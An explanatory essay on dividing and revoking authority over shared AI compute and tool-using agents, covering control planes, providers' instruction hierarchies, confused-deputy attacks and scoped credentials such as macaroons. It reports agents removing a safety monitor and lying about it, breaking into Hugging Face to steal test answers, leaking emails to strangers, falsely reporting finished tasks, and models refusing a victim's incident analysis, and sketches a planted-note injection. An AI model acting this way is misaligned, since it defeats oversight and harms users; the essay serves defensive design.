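# Distributed authority and revocable privileges in shared AI compute and agent systems

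## What would it mean for no one to hold total control?

Large AI models run in data centres on racks of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together on a single job. Few organisations own and run every part of such a system. One company designs the chips, another powers and cools the building, a third may supply the model, and the users often belong to none of the three. AI agents now do some of the work of running these systems. They are programs built around a language model that can start jobs, move data and spend money as well as produce text.

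Distributed authority means dividing power over a shared system so that no single party can do everything with it. Revocable privileges are powers that whoever granted them can take back. The designers of early time-sharing computers, which let many people use one machine, worked out much of the vocabulary for both ideas in the 1960s and 1970s. How well that vocabulary applies to AI chips and agents depends on who the parties are, what each can already do without asking, and what "control" means.

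### The parties and their default powers

An AI chip runs its maker's software before anyone else's. This firmware is low-level code that the maker writes and signs, and the maker decides which versions the chip will accept. The maker can also attach conditions to a sale. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported in December that Nvidia, the dominant maker, requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, which tracks where the chips are, and will send inspectors to look at the machines, even though the cloud companies own them.

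The facility operator controls the doors, power and cooling, which lets it shut down every machine but not start any programs on them. A cloud operator, often the same company, rents out the machines and runs the software that assigns them to customers. Its staff can usually pause, copy or delete what a customer runs, unless the customer has protection such as chips that keep memory encrypted while they compute. Within a cluster, a group of machines used as one, the administrator has the highest software rights and can add accounts, change the rules, read the logs and often erase them.

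The model provider holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and commonly lets customers use the model over a network without giving them a copy. It can swap in a new version, refuse a request or close an account. The deploying organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the model in its work. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines one such organisation's control layer by layer. The organisation controls its own records but cannot see the data on which the provider trained the model. A contract fixes where the provider stores the data, but the provider still runs the servers. The organisation can log the model's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. It has no control over the model itself, which the provider may update.

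Users can make requests and stop making them. Their other powers depend on the accounts the deploying organisation gives them, and much the same is true of agents.

Even if the state owns none of this hardware, it can exert authority over what lies within its borders by licensing exports, demanding data or ordering a shutdown. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that the US Senate was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026, would require location checks on advanced AI chips through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip. The industry association has called the mandate "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people privately told him otherwise, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

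### The control plane

Engineers divide a computing system into a data plane, which runs the models, stores the files and carries the traffic, and a control plane, which determines who may run what and where.

Kubernetes, for example, is open-source software that spreads work over many machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a control plane with a front end that takes requests, a store that holds the cluster's data, a scheduler that picks a machine for each new piece of work, and controllers that compare what is running with what should be. If a copy of a program goes missing, a controller starts another. A small program on each worker machine makes sure the assigned work is running. Anyone who can change the control plane's settings for what should run can therefore change what thousands of machines do. Cloud providers often operate the control plane for their customers, so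 a customer can rent whole machines without holding the system that directs them.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a threat model of how civilian authorities could lose control of AI infrastructure, divides "access to a data centre" into separate powers. An agent that can recommend where a job should run has much less power than one that can change the schedule, and both differ from one that can alter identity or network rules. The breakdown below is adapted from the paper's.

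| Layer | What its holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Enter the building; remove, replace or tamper with machines | Facility operator |
| Power and cooling | Stop everything, or favour one hall when supply is short | Facility operator |
| Firmware | Decide which low-level code the chips accept | Chip maker, with the operator installing it |
| Network | Connect or cut off any machine, user or monitor | Cloud operator |
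| Identity | Issue, extend and cancel everybody's credentials | Administrator, or an outside login company |
| Workload admission | Accept or refuse a job | Administrator |
| Scheduling | Decide which accepted job runs, where and when | Software, in some places agents |

These layers depend on one another, and identity probably matters more than its place in the list suggests, because whoever controls it can lock out the person who has come to stop something. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a remote shutdown switch is not an independent safeguard if it shares a network or login system with the machines it is meant to stop. They want at least one shutdown procedure that authenticated local staff can carry out on site. They also advise counting control planes rather than company names, since two brands that share a control plane will fail together.

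### How an agent comes to hold credentials

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database query or a command that submits a job, and writes a request to use one of them. An ordinary program called the runtime carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol.

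Most useful tools restrict access, so the agent needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens), which are strings that a service accepts as proof of permission. The deploying organisation issues these when it sets up the agent, and the runtime typically stores them and attaches them to each request. One action can therefore involve four parties: the user who made the request, the model that selected the step, the runtime that holds the key and the service that receives the call.

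A service that receives an agent's request may see little besides the agent's access token. Suppose a user asks for a summary of one letter, but the agent's token opens the whole mailbox. A request to forward every message would then carry a valid token too. The token establishes only who is calling, so Surapani and colleagues separate that check, authentication, from authorisation, which determines whether this particular call falls within what a person delegated.

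### Permission, authority and effective control

A principal is a person, organisation or agent to which the rules grant permissions and the system attributes their use. A permission is a single operation that the rules let a principal perform on a resource, such as reading a file or cancelling a job. Authority is wider and covers whatever a principal can bring about, directly or through others, given all the permissions in the system.

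The distinction between permission and authority comes from *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), which explains it with a password file. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob doesn't, but Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file, even though the list of permissions doesn't grant it to him. His authority depends on how Alice behaves as well as on the rules.

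Control also depends on who can change the access rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with the question of whether someone named O'Hara can get at file X. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on upwards.

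A principal holds total authority if it can bring about every consequential outcome alone, including changing the rules and preventing others from stopping it. Which outcomes count as consequential will vary, but Saltzer and Schroeder's three kinds of security violation are a reasonable starting point: reading information without authorization, altering it without authorization, and keeping authorized users out.

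Under so strict a definition, few parties to a shared AI system hold total authority, so its absence is a weak guarantee. The company that runs the power supply may be unable to read a single file, yet it can stop every user's work in a second. For each outcome, one has to ask who could bring it about and with whose help. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bases a formal measure on that question and illustrates it with a bank. A clerk who can pay compensation directly has unilateral authority over the payment. If the clerk can only request it and a reviewer can only approve it, neither can pay alone, but the bank can still compensate its client.

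Having the power to give an order is also different from having the order work. For Sahoo and Shenk, whose own worked model concerns separately approved permissions that together defeat a lawful stop, a principal has effective control over a function when it meets four conditions:

1. It can form an accurate enough view of the relevant state.
2. It can issue an authenticated instruction, one that the system accepts as genuine.
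3. The system carries out the instruction within the time required.
4. It can verify the result with evidence that does not come wholly from the system under control.

Sahoo and Shenk call legal authority without these conditions nominal control. A government could easily end up with only this if it bought its own chips but left a foreign company to run the control plane, the logins and the monitoring. Officials would learn what the chips were doing from the company's dashboard, which might be wrong. Their orders would count only if the company's login system recognised them. The company's staff or software would then carry out the orders, possibly after a delay, and the proof that a job had stopped would come from the same dashboard. The government would have clear title to every chip but meet none of the four conditions. A tenant with a prompt provider, a tested stop procedure and its own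 means of measurement could meet all four on machines it does not own. Sahoo and Shenk therefore argue that ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for operational control.

### Three older rules

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. Miller and Shapiro later complained that the rule could be read as least permission or as least authority, which are very different. As an example of ordinary practice, they described a game of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for saving the game. On the operating systems of 2003, it could do everything its user could, including read the user's email.

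Separation of duties requires at least two distinct principals for a sensitive outcome, so that nobody can both propose and approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with bringing a version of this to computing in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single deception or breach of trust will open it. Bank deposit boxes work this way. David Clark and David Wilson gave the rule its commercial form in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that companies care less about secrecy than about honest records, and that the traditional protection against a dishonest employee is to split the work. This protection fails if employees collude, but otherwise no one can complete a purchase alone, because one person authorises it, another records that the goods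 arrived and another approves the payment.

In a computer system that copies an office hierarchy, each manager can override the access rules of everyone below them. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing checked how the highest managers used this power. The remedies they listed were to record each override, delay it by a day, hold it until a second person tried to make the same change, or wait for a signal from one designated principal, which they likened to a court order.

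Revocation means withdrawing authority already granted, so that the system refuses later uses of it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate why this is hard with a user named Doe, who gives another user, Smith, a capability for some stored data. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and what its holder may do with it. Doe then realises that the data include something confidential, but Smith has stored a copy of the token. Doe's only recourse is to destroy the data, which also harms the users Doe still trusts. To solve this, David Redell proposed issuing tokens that point to an intermediate record, which in turn points to the data. Doe can give Smith a separate record and destroy it to revoke Smith's access. This is still difficult if Smith is using the data at that moment, because cutting Smith off may ruin the work in progress, while letting Smith finish may defeat the purpose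 of revoking access.

### An invented example: three universities and one cluster

In this invented example, three universities, North, East and West, have together bought 512 GPUs. A hosting firm houses and powers the machines and administers the cluster, including its accounts. A model provider supplies the language model, over the network, for three agents, one for each university. Each agent schedules jobs for its own university's researchers. It may use about 120,000 GPU-hours a month, a third of the cluster's capacity, and may spend up to €40,000 a month on outside compute when the queue is long.

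North and West cannot read East's medical data while a job is using them, but the hosting firm's administrator can do so alone unless East has paid for encrypted memory. The administrator can also change each university's share of the machines, cancel anybody's jobs and close the accounts through which the universities would object. These powers come close to total authority over the cluster itself. Although the three universities own every chip, even their unanimous vote does not stop a job until somebody at the firm acts on it.

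Each agent can spend its university's €40,000 in an afternoon without anyone's consent. The hosting firm has no permission to spend any of it. But if the agents' runtimes are on the cluster, as they might be for convenience, the administrator can copy the agents' keys and spend the money too.

The model provider has no account on the cluster, but all three agents act on its model's output. A faulty or malicious update to the model could make them cancel jobs and use up budgets at all three universities on the same day. The provider therefore has a great deal of authority over the cluster, even though it holds no permissions there.

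Disabling the GPUs through firmware requires both the chip maker, which can write the firmware but not install it, and the hosting firm, which can install it but not sign it. The hosting firm can always cut the power on its own, though.

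## Whose instructions count when providers, users and agents disagree?

A control plane checks a credential before it cancels a job, but a language model has no comparable check on its input. The deploying organisation's standing instructions, a user's request and the contents of a web page the agent has opened all reach the model as text. When they conflict, the model's output will follow one over another. Model providers have published rules on which should prevail.

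### The published orders of precedence

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

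OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself and bind everybody. Below them come OpenAI's other instructions to the model, then the developer's, then the user's. For example, a developer can restrict a cooking app to questions about food, and a user can't lift that restriction by asking about taxes. Most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers or users may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separated these defaults from the root-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

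Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic first, then "operators" (businesses that deploy Claude), then users, though the ranking isn't strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, following odd instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. It should trust a user as it would an adult member of the public. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Anthropic's official processes make the final decisions on safety, but Claude may decline a seriously unethical request even from Anthropic, and should distrust unverified messages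 supposedly from the company.

In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI's values remain rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and the October revision probably widened the difference. Rules make it easier for a business to predict what a model will do. Judgment may work better in cases no rule covers, but the business will learn what the model decided only afterwards.

In both documents, the provider wrote the ranking and put itself at the top. Both describe what the provider is trying to train, and neither can block a request the way a control plane can. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

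### Where a ranking runs out

A ranking by role can't settle a dispute between two people who have the same role. Suppose two users, both researchers at North, one of the three universities in the earlier example, each tell the university's scheduling agent to run their job first. Unless the university has said who decides, the agent may follow whichever message came last or sounded more urgent, and the model will in effect be allocating the university's computing time.

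Anthropic's constitution lets operators divide authority among users, so that one person might direct a project's design and another its resources. But the operator has to set this up, and the software around the model may make it hard. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one person but come to involve several. They point out that standard chat formats have a single "user" role, and that training rewards the model for a good answer to that one user. The risks in the studies include assistants showing one person's stored data to another, or mistaking a bystander's speech for the user's.

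Messages from other agents raise a different difficulty, because an agent has to decide whether to believe them as well as whether to obey them. Anthropic defines users by their role in the conversation, so an agent can be a user. If an agent has no such role, Claude should treat its instructions as information rather than orders. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, tool results and quoted documents similarly had no authority unless a developer or user granted it. These rules are sensible protection against strangers, but they only cover whether to obey. If West's agent writes to North's that the two universities have agreed to swap Tuesday's hours, North's agent shouldn't treat the message as an order, but it still has to work out whether the universities agreed, and West's agent may be the only one it can ask.

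An owner may start an agent and then leave it unattended. Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to avoid delays, such as asking a question while continuing other work or making reversible choices, and that it be most willing to pause just before a destructive step. OpenAI lets its model consider how a user would react to new information, but the model may not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. Both approaches depend on someone eventually answering. If the owner has changed jobs, the agent could wait indefinitely or start following whoever still writes to it.

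People outside the conversation have the weakest position. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had moved its principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. He cites an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice. It could still matter on a shared cluster, because the side effects of one user's job may affect other tenants who never agreed to the override.

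### The right to act and the power to stop

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate from its ownership, which get mixed up in these disputes. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on somebody's behalf, and that person can revoke it. The owner keeps the agent running, directly or through a contractor, and can suspend it or shut it down.

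One party can control an agent's right to act while another controls the running program. Ferreira's example is a vendor that operates an agent for a customer. Suppose the agent buys laboratory supplies. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its right to buy, but the customer can't stop the program, which is still running on the vendor's machines and whose password may still work at the supplier's shop. The vendor can't extend the right to buy, but it can shut the agent down. Purchases then stop at once, perhaps halfway through an order, even though the customer's mandate is still valid.

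The hosting firm and the universities have the same relationship if the scheduling agents run on the firm's cluster. An administrator who suspends North's agent doesn't cancel North's mandate, and North could in principle start the agent somewhere else. North can withdraw the mandate by letter, but it then depends on the firm to read the letter and act on it.

Ferreira assigns responsibility along the same lines. The person who granted a mandate is responsible for the agent's behaviour while it is in force, and the current owner is responsible when there is no mandate. With or without a mandate, every agent should have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and its rule leaves hard cases. For example, if the vendor installs a new model and the agent then orders ten times too much, the agent was acting under the customer's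 mandate but the vendor's change caused the loss, so the two parties would have to settle by contract who pays.

The service on which an agent acts may also object. A shop may let a customer buy by hand, for example, but not want programs doing it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) examine who should decide, using an economic model of a user, an agent company and a platform. If the platform can refuse at will, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform might lock them out after they have spent the money. If the user can always insist on using an agent, the agent company invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which the platform must admit any agent that meets set standards, including revocability and an audit trail, and may refuse any other. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning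 with assumed values and don't estimate any actual dispute. They also acknowledge that platforms have mixed motives, because blocking automated access can both protect other customers and shut out a competitor.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) made agents accessible to people who had no authority over them. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a mailbox, file storage and an account on the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions.

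In this study, each agent's owner was the person who set it up, administered its machine and could change or revoke its permissions. The owner had both the authority and the ability to stop the agent. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

In one case study, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners and disclosed 124 email records. The non-owners didn't need to break into a mailbox, because they could talk to the agents, the agents could read the mail, and no access rule separated the conversation from the mailbox. Miller and Shapiro's password file example works the same way, with Alice in the agent's role.

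The other cases included people who impersonated an owner, and an agent that disabled its whole email program to try to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, and it never properly checked that the secret was gone. Agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. The researchers also describe failed attempts to get agents to comply, including requests to help forge emails and to tamper with data.

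Shapira and colleagues call the work exploratory. It is good evidence that such failures occur when agents have realistic access, since one example is enough to establish that. It doesn't show how often they occur, because the participants chose their own attacks and the paper presents eleven representative cases rather than a count of failures over a known number of attempts. It also isn't a fair comparison of Kimi and Claude, because the agents ran on separate servers and interacted with different people.

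Two features of the study limit what one can infer about other systems. No one had restricted the agents' tools, so the study tested the models' judgment about whom to obey and doesn't show how much ordinary access rules would have helped. Humans also started most of the actions, partly because the scheduling software kept failing, so the study shows little about agents left alone for long periods. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may well be harder to persuade, but they will still have trouble telling an owner from a stranger if they have only a chat display name to go on.

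### The confused deputy

The weakness is older than language models. The programmer Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics on its use.
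2. The same directory contained the company's billing records. Customers had no permission to write to them.
3. The compiler let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it covered the directory, and opened the file.
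5. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

Every component worked as its designers intended. The compiler was a deputy for both the company that had given it a permission and the customer who had given it a file name, and it had no way to specify which of them it was acting for when it opened the file. The operating system could detect only that the request came from the compiler. Hardy's remedy was a capability, which combines a file's name with the permission to use it, so that customers could pass the compiler only files they could already write to.

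An agent is a more exposed deputy than the compiler because almost any text it reads might work as an instruction, whereas Tymshare's customers could confuse the compiler only through a file name. Suppose a researcher at West leaves a note in a shared folder saying that North's long training job is faulty and the administrators want it cancelled. The researcher has no permission to cancel North's jobs, but North's agent does, and it reads the folder for news about the queue. If the agent acts on the note, it sends a cancellation under its own valid credential. The control plane accepts the cancellation, the log attributes it to North, and West's job moves up.

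### How a chain loses its principal

Agents also delegate to one another, and the same mistake can occur at every handover. Suppose Dana, a researcher at North, may approve up to €2,000 of outside computing. She asks North's agent, which can spend €40,000 a month, for results by Friday. The agent passes the job to a vendor's purchasing agent, saying that North needs the machines by Friday and has approved the budget. The purchasing agent orders €9,000 worth of machines from a cloud company, which checks the vendor's credential, finds it valid, and starts the job.

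Each party could verify the one immediately before it. Dana's name and her €2,000 limit disappeared at the first handover, when North's agent used its own spending permission and described the request in its own words. The cloud company's records show an order from the vendor, and the vendor's records show a request from North. An investigator with only those records couldn't tell whether anyone entitled to spend €9,000 had agreed to do so. Ferreira notes more generally that the party assigning a subtask may not be the one the whole chain is working for.

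A precedence rule applies separately at each step in a chain of delegation. Under Anthropic's constitution, when Claude directs other agents, it relates to them as an operator or user relates to Claude. The rule therefore doesn't prevent the last agent in the chain from exceeding what the person at the start could allow, even when that agent correctly follows its own user.

Both providers have tried to close the gap. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Anthropic asks Claude to treat it as a report that someone approved. Anthropic also says that delegation down a chain can't expand the authority to approve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October revision tells the model not to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. These rules would help if every agent in the chain followed them. Under them, North's agent shouldn't have turned Dana's request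 into an approved budget, and the purchasing agent should have gone back and asked. But the cloud company can't check whether the agents followed the rules unless the credential carries Dana's limit along the whole chain.

### A victim that could not use the tools

The danger discussed so far is an agent that obeys too readily. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had the opposite problem in July 2026, when providers' safeguards stopped it from investigating a break-in to its own systems.

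Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with leading commercial models, accessed through APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), the company later identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

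Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work without asking anyone's permission. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument. In its own disclosure, the company takes a more moderate position. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving their systems, and says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

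Providers have a serious reason for the restriction, since an attacker who wants to repair a broken exploit could send the same code as an analyst who wants to understand it, and could claim to be the victim. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if very few of those people mean harm, so an honest defender may be refused too.

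The intrusion showed what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had made the models less likely to refuse such work and ran them without the filters it uses in its products. The models got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

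Providers also answer to governments. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after learning of a way around the cyber safeguards in one of them. A provider that relaxed its rules a month later for a stranger who seemed credible would have taken a considerable commercial risk.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the models were able to analyse the logs, and that the problem was that the provider couldn't confirm that the logs came from Hugging Face's systems or that an authorised security team was asking. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, proposes that such requests carry verifiable evidence of their origin and purpose, so that a provider could grant a narrow exception. The diagnosis seems right, but OpenMined is recommending its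 own approach and hasn't shown that it would have worked during an attack.

OpenAI's remedy was to admit Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives defenders access to more of its models' security abilities. This helps a company that applies before it is attacked, but the provider still chooses whom to trust. Hugging Face had the right to read its own logs, but it had no control over a model that somebody else was running. It gained that control by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An attacker who downloads the same model has the same control, and Z.ai can't switch off either copy.

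## How can an agent be given only the authority its task needs?

Dana's €2,000 limit never reached the cloud company because no credential included it. Least privilege requires a credential that can't be used to buy €9,000 worth of machines, no matter which agent presents it or what text that agent has read.

### Access lists and capabilities

A system can record permissions in an access list, which stays with the resource and names the principals who may use it, or in capabilities, which are tokens that the principals hold themselves. When North's agent asks to cancel a job, a control plane that uses an access list identifies the caller and looks for its name on the list. With a capability, the control plane needs to check only that the token is genuine and covers the operation.

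Lists make it easy for an owner to see who has access and to remove a name. They work less well when one principal acts for another, because all of an agent's permissions apply to every call it makes, whatever prompted the call. Security engineers call this ambient authority. It explains how a note in a shared folder could lead North's agent to cancel North's own training job. If the agent had held only a capability for viewing the queue while reading the folder, the note might still have misled it, but the agent could not have cancelled the job.

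A capability can still be too broad, such as a token that gives access to a whole mailbox. Surapani and colleagues found nothing in the literature they reviewed that applied capabilities strictly all the way from the human to the tool. They expect practical systems to combine methods, using roles for broad entitlements, capabilities for delegation, and checks on details such as the time or recipient of a call.

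### Adding caveats to a macaroon

Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another principal to act on one's behalf. Attenuation means narrowing that authority as it is passed, so that the receiver never gets more than the giver holds. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

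Macaroons rely on a standard function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody without it can forge one or work back to the key. The paper's example is a service that stores data in numbered chunks:

1. The service keeps a root key K to itself. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random identifier and computes the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). The macaroon consists of the identifier and s₀, and gives access to everything.
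2. The holder adds a restriction, or caveat, such as "chunks 100 to 500", and replaces the signature with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat).
3. The next holder adds "read only" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat) in the same way.
4. When somebody presents the macaroon, the service starts from K and repeats the whole chain. If its result matches the signature, it checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

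A new holder can add a caveat using only the latest signature, but removing one would require the signature before it, which the holder never received. Adding a more generous caveat doesn't loosen the existing restrictions, because the service requires every caveat to be met.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, for example that the user is logged in to another service and belongs to a particular group there. North could use one to require confirmation from its finance office for large orders.

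Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons' only real advantages over older systems built on public-key certificates are speed and ease of adoption. Only the service with the root key can verify a macaroon, so an outside auditor can't. Anyone who obtains a copy of a macaroon can use it wherever its caveats allow.

### Dana's order with the limit attached

Suppose that the cloud company issues North a macaroon for its account, and each party passes on a narrowed copy.

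| Step | New holder | Permitted operations | Total spending | Other caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company issues the macaroon | North | {order, cancel, read bills} | €40,000 a month | None |
| 1. North delegates | Dana | {order, cancel} | €2,000 | Until 31 December |
| 2. Dana delegates | North's agent | {order, cancel} | €2,000 | GPU machines only, until Friday at 18:00 |
| 3. North's agent delegates | Vendor's purchasing agent | {order} | €1,500 | GPU machines only, until Thursday at noon |

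North's agent has held back €500 to pay for moving the data. If the purchasing agent tries to use this macaroon to order €9,000 worth of machines, the cloud company refuses without needing to know who Dana is or whether any of the agents understood her.

The macaroon alone can't enforce the spending limits. The company also has to keep a running total, because if it compared each order separately with the €1,500 limit, the purchasing agent could place ten orders of €1,500. It has to count those orders against Dana's €2,000 as well, or North's agent, which still has its own copy, could spend another €2,000. The company must also be able to check each caveat. "Only for Dana's thesis" would be useless, because the company can't tell what a job is for.

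If the vendor has its own account with the cloud company, Dana's macaroon doesn't stop it from ordering €9,000 worth of machines there. But the vendor would be spending its own money and would have to persuade North to pay.

### The overlap between user and agent

If North's agent pays for Dana's machines out of the €40,000 a month it can spend for all its researchers, her caveats never apply. One remedy is to allow only what both the user and the agent may do, which is the intersection of their permissions. For spending, the lower of their two limits applies. Dana could spend no more than €2,000 through the agent, and a dean who may approve €100,000 would still be held to the agent's €40,000.

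Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration with three users, four agents and five protected documents. An agent can open a document for a user only if both of them have access to it. One user, Bob, has access to the finance and administration departments and can open three of the documents. Through an agent cleared for finance and engineering, he can open only two, a finance document and one that is open to everybody. Another agent is cleared for every department, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he has no right to see them. Each time an agent delegates, the new token includes a record of the previous actor, so the document service can check the whole chain and allow only what everyone in it is permitted to do. In Dana's case, that record would have kept her name on the order.

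The demonstration refuses any request that isn't made on behalf of a user. This default is safe, but it would stop North's agent from rearranging the queue at three in the morning, when nobody has asked it to. The intersection also doesn't depend on the task. If Bob wants a summary of one financial report, his agent can still read every financial document that he can.

### Credentials that expire with the task

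*The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock and published by the network company Cloudflare, also limits an agent's permissions by task. Somebody writes a template for each kind of task, such as a nightly reconciliation of accounts that may read three tables and post to one channel. When an agent starts work, the system intersects the template with the permissions of the agent and of whoever started it, then applies the resource owner's rules. The result is the most the agent is allowed to do in that run. It can ask for less, but it needs a newly authorised task to get more.

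The credential expires no later than the task, often within minutes, so the authority lapses without anyone withdrawing it. It works only with a second key, which the runtime holds and the model never sees, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. DPoP, one existing standard for this, proves the address a request is sent to but doesn't cover the request's contents. Silverlock therefore proposes that the runtime fix the full request before the check and send exactly that version.

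Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a lasting identity and raise its privileges only while a particular job requires it. Microsoft also describes how permissions otherwise grow. A team gives an agent broad read access because that is quick, and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team then grants more access than the agent needs and seldom reviews it. Cloudflare and Microsoft both sell security products, and they offer advice here, not test results.

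Expiry times are hard to get right. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may outlast its task or expire before the task is finished, and that overly frequent renewal requests from agents push users towards choosing "remember my approval".

### Using a secret without holding it

Even a narrow, short-lived token can be misused if the agent holds it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization by exposure" for the usual arrangement, in which the runtime holds a reusable secret. Text that misleads the agent may also trick it into revealing that secret. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent "skills", or add-ons, that found exploitable credential leaks in 520.

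Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) lets an agent cause a single use of a secret without receiving the secret. A separate program, the custodian, stores the secret in encrypted form. If Dana had to approve an order, the protocol would work like this:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, o, such as an order for four particular machines at €1,450. The proposal includes an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out.
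2. The custodian generates a random number, r, that is good for one approval, and sends it to Dana's device with the proposal.
3. The device shows Dana the order. If she approves, her passkey signs the value H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)). H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the label is a fixed piece of text that identifies the purpose of the signature. The same approval produces a key that unlocks the custodian's store.
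4. The custodian recomputes the value from the order it received. If anybody has changed the price, the signature won't match.
5. If the signature does match, the custodian unlocks the secret, places the order and returns only the result to the agent.

An attacker in full control of the agent could propose orders but couldn't place them without an approval. The protocol would also help against the hosting firm's administrator, who in the earlier example could copy the agents' keys from their runtimes. As long as the custodian ran somewhere else, the runtimes would contain no keys.

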